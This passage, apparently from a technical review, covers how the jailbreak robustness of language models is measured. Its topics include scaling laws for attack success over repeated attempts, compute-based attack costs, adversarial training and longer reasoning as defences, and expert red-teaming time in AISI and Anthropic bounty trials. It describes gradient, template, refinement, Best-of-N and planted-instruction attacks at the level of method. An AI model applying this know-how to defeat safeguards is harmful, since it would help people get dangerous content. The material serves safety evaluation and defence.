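In the example above, an attacker would need about 8,800 attempts per request to break 90% of the list. If α were 0.8 instead of 0.4, about 940 would be enough. Under the paper's formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, although the paper says it grows quickly.

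The team checked the estimate for τ = 95% on three combinations, using 200 attempts per request. It predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Budget@τ resembles the work factor of older security fields because it expresses strength as effort, but it measures the effort of only one particular attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a second published jailbreak, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274, although the model had not changed. Attempts also differ in price, so the number of attempts alone doesn't determine an attack's cost.

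### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged the idea that success follows a clean power law. Biroli's model assigns each request a barrier, equal to −log p, and assumes that barriers roughly follow a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than they would be under a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises with the number of attempts instead of staying constant, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent was about 0.1 at two attempts and passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

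Biroli fitted the model to results from 100 altered versions of each request, then compared its predictions with an independent run of 10,000. On two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the predicted unbroken share was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and nearly 2 on the larger one. The two methods were equally accurate on the smaller model up to about 300 attempts, so the choice between them matters mostly when forecasting more attempts than that. Feng and colleagues had noticed that their own errors were more often underestimates, as Biroli's model would predict.

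The experiment is a better test of the curve's shape than of a way to forecast success from few responses, because Biroli collected 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of the 100 altered versions) to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. Most of the runs used an attack that adds noise inside the model, which requires white-box access, but a smaller test with the alterations from Best-of-N gave similar results.

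The judge was unreliable too. It flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful, while the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%, and a human check confirmed only 14% of its flags on the smaller model. Biroli repeated the forecasts with the HarmBench judge, and again with only the responses that both judges flagged. The model's forecasts were still better than the Beta distribution's, so the finding about the curve's shape is more reliable than any of the success rates.

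Biroli was partly answering Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, who had reported a different departure from the power law. They found that the failure rate over k attempts follows a power law when the attacker merely repeats a request. When the attacker adds a strong attack text, it falls much faster:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The paper calls the added text a prompt injection, but the user supplies it, so this report calls it a jailbreak. The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of getting a harmful answer. The attack had this effect on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, while the growth in success against a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

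Biroli suggests that the exponential phase occurs because the list of requests is finite. Once the attacker has almost certainly broken every request except the hardest, they can still fail only on that one, and the chance of failing on a single request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli repeated the analysis on samples of different sizes, the exponential phase began later for larger samples.

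Both explanations could be right. A strong attack may make the hardest requests much easier, which removes the tail behind the power law, and a short list may have no such tail. Biroli used random noise, not the optimised attack texts that Halder and colleagues studied, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer list would remove the exponential from their results. In either case, a power law fitted to a small budget would make the model look safer at large budgets than it is. Unbreakable requests would make it look less safe than it is, because the success rate stops rising when only they are left.

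### Time to the first jailbreak

A tester can also describe how success grew within the budget without assuming a formula for the curve. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) borrows survival analysis from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live even though some are still alive when the study ends. Similarly, when a request is still unbroken at the end of the budget, the tester knows how many attempts it survived but not how many more it would have taken to break it. Statisticians call such cases "censored".

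The team attacked AI agents, which are models that can operate software tools, using 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker tried up to 10 strategies on each version, and each strategy was a conversation of up to 10 turns. The discovery curve shows the total share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Adding up these ten values gives a single score, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. If the attacker breaks 60% of tasks with the first strategy and no more after that, the score is 6. If it breaks the same 60% only with the tenth strategy, the score is 0.6. The final success rate is 60% in both cases, but the attacker needs ten strategies to reach it in the second case and only one in the first.

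By this measure, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next was the least robust of the five, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most robust.

Talokar and colleagues also estimated the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy breaks a task that has resisted all the earlier ones. Comparing hazards on the same task shows the effect of a single condition, such as the attacker's language. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacking in Urdu multiplied the hazard by between 1.18 and 2.08 compared with English. For Qwen3-Next, attacking in Telugu multiplied it by between 0.44 and 0.74. The conversations suggest that Qwen3-Next often used its tools badly in languages other than English and failed to complete the harmful task, so the lower hazard doesn't necessarily mean that it was more cautious in Telugu.

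### Rare failures among many queries

Developers also have to consider failures spread over many different queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict such failures before release. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest score should grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend this line to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce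 a harmful answer.

The team generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of failure among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But a developer who has seen no failures could still use the forecast to judge whether to expect one.

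Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's output probabilities. An outsider who sees only text would have to run each query many times. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that used repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time that some query would produce harmful instructions more often than not.

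The researchers' largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular model handles billions a day. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and the forecasts do not cover this.

### When extrapolation fails

All these forecasts depend on the attempts being different from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own experiments didn't meet this condition. They had sent an identical request 100 times to a model set to choose the most likely word at every step, so they had in effect repeated a single attempt. Nothing looked wrong, because every response was genuine. They reran the whole experiment with randomness in the model's outputs. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts.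 In their corrected runs, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, ASR@100 will be 63%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers. An informal manual review put it at 42%, which would mean that more than half of the successes counted by the phrase-matching judge were false.

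A forecast also depends on the list of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other requests, because α and β describe the chosen list under a particular attack and judge. Their average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points when they used 80 of the 159 requests, and Biroli successfully predicted half of a list from the other half. However, each test drew its random samples from a single list. A developer who tests mostly crude, obviously criminal requests has little basis for a forecast about subtle ones.

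Success is hardest to forecast for attackers who learn from their failures. If each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, the easiest requests succeed first and progress slows, so doubling the attempts can at most double the success rate. Google DeepMind's agents exceeded that limit against Gemini 4 Argon. They broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, which implies at most 28% within 320, but they reached 34%. Luck could explain a difference of six scenarios in 100, but the agents also shared notes, so their later queries had a better chance of success than their first ones.

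## How does the result depend on computing power on each side?

Some attempts to break a safeguard need far more computing power than others. Sending a request in a ready-made disguise takes one pass through the model, while one step of a gradient attack can take more than a hundred. A success rate after ten attempts therefore doesn't show how much computation the attacker needed.

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of basic arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on the hardware. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) was an early proposal to report the FLOPs spent on each jailbreak as the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a set of measures modelled on the work factor used in older security fields.

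### The cost of one step

A language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. One pass through a model with N parameters, on a text of L tokens, therefore costs

C ≈ 2NL.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, that is 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues used this formula to calculate the cost of three attacks:

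- The template attack applies one of eight ready-made disguises to the request, chosen at random. Each step costs one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge.
- The refinement attack also uses a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite the request after reading the target's last reply.
- The gradient attack adds a short string of tokens to the request and improves it step by step. Each step computes gradients, tries 128 altered strings on the target and keeps the best.

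The gradient calculation costs about as much as three more passes, so a step of the gradient attack costs

131 × 2NL(input) + 2NL(answer) + the cost of the judge.

The input is shorter than a typical answer. Based on the average lengths in the paper, a gradient step requires about 50 times as much computation by the target as a template step, but a tester who counts steps treats the two as equal.

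### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues use a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of requests broken within a given number of steps against the average FLOPs used per request up to that point. They summarise each curve with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute used per request when the attack has first broken half the requests. Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk increases per unit of compute. Its printed formula gives an average risk with no unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP.

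The team attacked ten open-weight models with up to ten steps per request, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar collection, JailbreakBench. They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table gives the HarmBench results for the nine models they attacked directly. Each cell shows the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, followed by the attack success rate after ten steps.

| Target model | Gradient attack | Refinement attack | Template attack |
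|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
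| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5 7B, the gradient attack needed about 18 times as much computation as the template attack to succeed on half the requests, and it still succeeded on fewer by the tenth step. An earlier paper, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026), compared four kinds of attack on a common FLOPs scale. In that comparison, attacks that rewrite prompts used computation more efficiently than attacks based on optimisation. The fitted curves show success rising quickly at first and then levelling off.

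"Not reached" means that the attack succeeded on fewer than half the requests within ten steps. It tried at most 1,280 strings, while a full run of the well-known gradient method tries 256,000. Qwen3 4B therefore resisted a very short gradient attack, but a developer can't conclude from this that it resists gradient attacks in general.

The Tulu 3 results show how robustness changes over a model's training. SFT trains the base model on example answers, DPO then trains it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and RLVR rewards it for answers that a program can check. The SFT version was the hardest to break with all three attacks. By the end of training, the template attack's success rate had risen from 50% to 90%, and the compute it needed to reach 50% risk had halved. Ordinary success rates show most of this loss of robustness. Counting FLOPs is more informative about the SFT version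 under the gradient and refinement attacks, neither of which broke half the requests. The refinement attack was about seven times as efficient, which made it the greater threat from an attacker with limited computing power.

### Does a larger model cost more to break?

Going from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk 20-fold under the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold under the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

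Part of this contrast comes from how the computation is counted. Each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation, so running the target would take about 15 times as much even if an attack needed the same number of steps on both models. The template attack's total rises much less because it includes the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses about the same amount of computation whichever target it grades. The judge uses roughly 100 times as much computation as the 0.5B model does to write an answer, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs goes to grading, which a real attacker could do by simply reading the answer.

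The success rates are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the team counted computation. After ten steps, the gradient attack had succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest, while the template attack's rate was 99% on the smallest and 94% on the largest. Size helped more against the gradient attack, but comparing 20 with 2.8 is a poor way to measure how much more.

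The absolute compute totals are also doubtful. The paper gives the judge's average input as at least 1,800 tokens, which by its own formula would take about 29 TFLOPs to process, yet it lists several whole attacks at less than 10 TFLOPs. The figures would roughly agree if the lengths were in characters instead of tokens. Comparisons between attacks on the same model are more reliable than the totals.

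### Safety training that helps against one attack and not another

Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training. The training reduced the refinement attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The template attack's success rate hardly changed, falling from 86% to 83%. A tester who used only the refinement attack would therefore report that the training had made the model safer, while one who used only the gradient attack would report the opposite.

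The reversal appeared again on JailbreakBench, where success fell from 96% to 74% under refinement and rose from 28% to 63% under the gradient attack. These differences are much larger than the variation between random seeds. Some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to resist the kind of attacks in its safety training, which were written in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why the trained model did worse than the original rather than equally well. They also compared only one pair of models, so other kinds of safety training may not have the same effect.

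Under the refinement attack, the original model was more robust than SafeRL when the attacker had little compute, but less robust when the attacker had more. On HarmBench, an attacker needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half the requests to SafeRL in the hardest category of harm as in the easiest.

### The same computation can buy a better attack

Attacks with the same computing budget can differ greatly in how often they succeed. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new gradient attacks by testing variations on 33 published methods. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Every method had a budget of 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per attack. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests past the model, and the best new one got 80%. A second, independent run of the design process produced a method that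 succeeded 75% of the time.

That budget is 300,000 TFLOPs, about 750 times what the gradient attack needed to succeed on half the requests to Qwen2.5 7B. The targets and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that one model is 750 times as robust as the other. But a ten-step test uses very little compute compared with what some researchers use for a single attack.

The best use of a budget also depends on how the budget is measured. Biroli worked this out for an attacker who can either alter a request again or ask for another answer to the same version. If the attacker pays per query, both options use the same amount of the budget, and the attacker should use a new version every time. If the budget is measured in FLOPs, another answer to the same version uses less of it because the model has already processed the input. In Biroli's fitted model, the best number of answers per version is about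 four if processing the input takes as much compute as writing one answer, and about nine if it takes four times as much.

### What more adversarial training achieves

Defenders can also use more computing power, for example for adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when both sides do so. Most of their tests used language models turned into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Using classifiers made it practical to test this range of sizes, and a wrong label clearly shows that an attack succeeded.

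Without special training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, a gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, some models were more vulnerable than models one-fiftieth their size.

For adversarial training, the team attacked the current model, added 200 attack examples, successful or not, to a pool, trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean examples, then repeated this. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

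Howe and colleagues then asked how much attack computation, A, was needed for a 2% success rate after the defender had spent D on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means that

A ∝ D^s.

The slope, s, was below 1 for every model size tested. If s were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled their computing power, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much as before to succeed equally often. If both sides doubled theirs, the attacker would succeed more often.

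For the same amount of defence compute, larger models tended to take more compute to attack. The team suggests that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, although that extrapolates from small classifiers. More efficient ways to generate training attacks might also let defenders achieve more with the same compute.

A developer trains a model once, while this attacker must repeat the computation for every input. In one test on the spam task, the attacker succeeded 50% of the time when using one millionth of the computation used to train the original model on each input. Adversarial training that used ten times that amount, equivalent to attacking ten inputs, reduced the success rate to below 10%. However, an attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak can also spread the computation over many inputs.

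The slope also depends on which attack the defender trained against. Training on the gradient attack, which added text at the end of the input, protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack that also added text there. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack text moved slightly earlier in the input, but no model reliably resisted attack text at the beginning. More computation made the models better at resisting attacks like those in training, but the slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the models had not trained against the attack.

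### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers instead of training it further. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning that the user doesn't see. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources separately, without training the models against the attacks.

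Longer reasoning protected the model best when the rules were clear. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker had planted instructions to give a wrong answer. For a fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It reached zero in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

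For requests for harmful help, the models resisted a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks better when they reasoned for longer. But longer reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could revise its requests in response to the model's answers, and this attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the judge then counted a permissible general answer as a success. If they are right, the test partly measured a disagreement between the judge and OpenAI's policies.

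The team also asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview. The red-teamers did not know how long the model would reason. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the team then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
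| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Going from the shortest to the longest reasoning roughly doubled the red-teamers' work but did not stop them. The three middle levels were about equally hard to attack. With only 20 successes per level, small differences may be due to chance.

Attackers can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) similarly reports that very long reasoning about a harmless problem can make a model less likely to refuse.

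Later studies confirmed some of the benefit but found that it holds only under certain conditions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open-weight models with 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning raised the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. It did not make the models better at refusing harmful requests, which matches the result for o1.

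The benefit also assumes that the attacker can't see the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer, longer reasoning made models less robust. One model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, because every additional token gives the model another chance to write something the attacker wants. The harm depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

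McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, looked at why reasoning helps less against altered images. In the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, a version of o1 that reads images misclassified 46% of a set of altered images, and still misclassified 39% with the largest amount of reasoning reported. McDonald and colleagues propose that a model must be robust enough to understand an altered input before it can use reasoning to apply the rules to it.

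McDonald and colleagues tested this on open-weight models with different amounts of adversarial training, using a white-box attack on the image. Telling the most robust model to ignore text in the image made the attack considerably harder. The same instruction gave no such protection to the model without adversarial training, which the attack broke. In another experiment, longer reasoning did little to protect a reasoning model until they trained the part that processes images to resist attacks. They therefore recommend using computing power for both adversarial training and reasoning, since each makes the other more useful.

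The result can still depend on which attack is used against newer models. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), a different attack never succeeded against the larger gpt-oss model at high effort. The same attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning and 76.3% with it, even though the model used more than 1,600 reasoning tokens. Developers can't assume that a given amount of additional reasoning always provides the same protection.

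### What FLOPs leave out

A FLOPs count includes the compute used to run an attack but not the work of inventing it. The template attack takes little compute to run because people had already written and shared its disguises. The agents in *Claudini* also built on earlier work, starting from 33 published methods, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in a related test when it started with only one. An attacker who has to find a method alone may spend weeks that the count leaves out, or may never find one.

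Access can limit an attacker more than computing power does. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't run the gradient attack on it, however much computing power they have. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated an attacker who instead uses another model's gradients, developing attacks on Qwen2.5 0.5B and using them against Qwen3 8B. The attacks succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

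*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues against using FLOPs as the only measure of effort. Outsiders usually don't know how much computation a closed model uses. Computation on the attacker's own machine also isn't interchangeable with queries to the target, because repeated queries can hit rate limits or get the attacker's account suspended. The paper proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target and counting calls to the attacker's own model separately.

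With a limit of 100 calls to each of five targets, the most successful of the 11 attacks compared succeeded on an average of 98.7% of HarmBench requests. It used an average of 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it may call its own model several times before each one. Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3%, with an average of 42.5 calls to the target and none to an attacking model. A single total in FLOPs would hide this difference, which matters because the first attack suits an attacker who is worried about detection, while Best-of-N suits one who has no model of their own.

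He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out the length and price of each call and the work of writing templates by hand. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting calls to the target, the attacking model and the judge separately, along with the number of candidate prompts tested and gradients computed. A reader could then estimate what an attacker with a particular budget would need, including the cost in dollars.

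None of these experiments shows how much computation it takes to break a leading commercial model. The largest model that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked had 8 billion parameters, and testing one target with 200 requests took at most about ten hours on a single graphics processor. They tested the models without classifiers or other surrounding safeguards, and none of their attacks was designed for a particular defence.

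## How much do the skill and time of human red-teamers matter?

Counting FLOPs leaves out the work of inventing an attack. Skilled people have done much of that work against the best-protected models, so some evaluators measure robustness in expert time, the hours experienced red-teamers need to break a safeguard. A developer can compare those hours with the effort it expects from a criminal. The measured time depends on who attacks, what counts as a break and when timing starts.

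### Ten minutes or seven hours

The best-known timings come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. The Institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on a wide range of malicious requests. They have found one in every system they tested, but the time they needed varied widely. In tests on requests about biological misuse, an expert took about 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, which the Institute describes as a 40-fold increase in effort.

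The expert used an attack that was already public on the first model but needed a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, and nobody knows how long the Institute would have needed without it. For this reason, the 40-fold difference in time doesn't show that the second model's safeguards are 40 times as strong. The improvement still matters, because the expert would hardly have spent seven hours on a new attack if a public one had worked. Someone who can only copy attacks would have broken the first model but probably not the second.

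The times also depend on luck, because each appears to come from a single successful attack. If an expert has the same chance of finding a break in every hour of work, a break after seven hours is consistent, at the 95% level, with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. Several experts would have to attack the same model independently to narrow that range.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two further comparisons:

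| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The same model can thus be 30 times as hard to break on one subject as on another. Companies have added classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, which do little for requests about anything else. The Institute also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect without hindering ordinary customers. A company can therefore accurately report strong protection against biological misuse while people on social media post easy, working jailbreaks for other requests.

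These comparisons used different standards for a break. In the first, the jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high share of the requests, whether or not its answers were accurate. In the other two, the answers had to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. That is harder to achieve, so the seven hours and the five hours can't be compared directly.

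The Institute did not time any novices. It expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. This is plausible, but it is an estimate by experts of how novices would perform.

A model's robustness seems to depend much less on its general ability than on the company's effort to protect it. Using results from a public contest, the Institute found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to companies' investment in extra classifiers and training.

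### The 2026 tests of OpenAI's models

In 2026, the Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the experts couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave them had a configuration problem.

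Safeguards may have improved between the two tests, even though six hours is close to the earlier seven. The new test concerned cyber misuse, and the Institute had previously seen much less progress outside biology. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the attackers had probably changed too. If the experts are better than they were in 2025, a safeguard that takes them six hours to break now is stronger than one that took them six hours then.

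Red-teamers build some of their skill into software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published in the New York Times, describes four of the Institute's experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own program to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually answered. An equally skilled outsider without such a program might need much longer, and a count of expert hours doesn't normally include the time spent writing the program.

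OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says the company wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The security vendor Penligent reports that the Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but the Institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar methods.

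OpenAI's search may have found many weaknesses that the company fixed before the experts could use them, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and machines.

### Anthropic's public trials

The Institute has a small team of specialists. Anthropic has instead asked hundreds of people with varied experience to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first trial, which lasted two months. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak.

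None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the detail points that a model without safeguards would earn. Under a stricter standard, requiring about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were combined. However, the prototype would have been impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

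One report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak had exploited a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count it as a break because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the extra text.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success would be of limited use to someone following a long technical process. In a simple model, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten, and only partial information otherwise. The chance of detailed answers to all ten steps would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but the questions in the trial varied in difficulty. More than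 30 reports succeeded on the easiest under the lenient standard, and only four on the hardest. An attacker could also look elsewhere for a missing step.

Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming is the low end of an estimate. The researchers split the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each participant was active, and adjusted the total using hours that some participants reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

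In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic challenged anyone to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two had not found one.

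These participants had help that a criminal would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers once it found a weakness.

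### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems that Anthropic tested through similar bounties, each with eight questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
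| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the attacks found against the first system worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the second system also worked on all eight and took 100 hours. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the January 2026 version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk attack they found took 30 hours.

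The trial's single find is modest evidence that the January 2026 version is harder to break than the first system. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 finds on average, but the chance of one or none would still be about 12% if finds occur independently. The trial is almost no evidence of an improvement over the two systems in between, because at their rate the chance of one find or none would be about 50%.

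Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with scoring guides, which probably helped the attackers. But it paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. It also replaced half the questions. Any of these changes could have affected the number of jailbreaks found per attempt, even if the classifiers had stayed the same.

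The 30 hours is the longest of the four systems' minimum times to a find, but this measure makes a system look more robust if people have tested it less, because the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find. The researchers recognise that such measures depend on the amount of testing, and treat the rate per attempt as their main result.

### Whether hours add up

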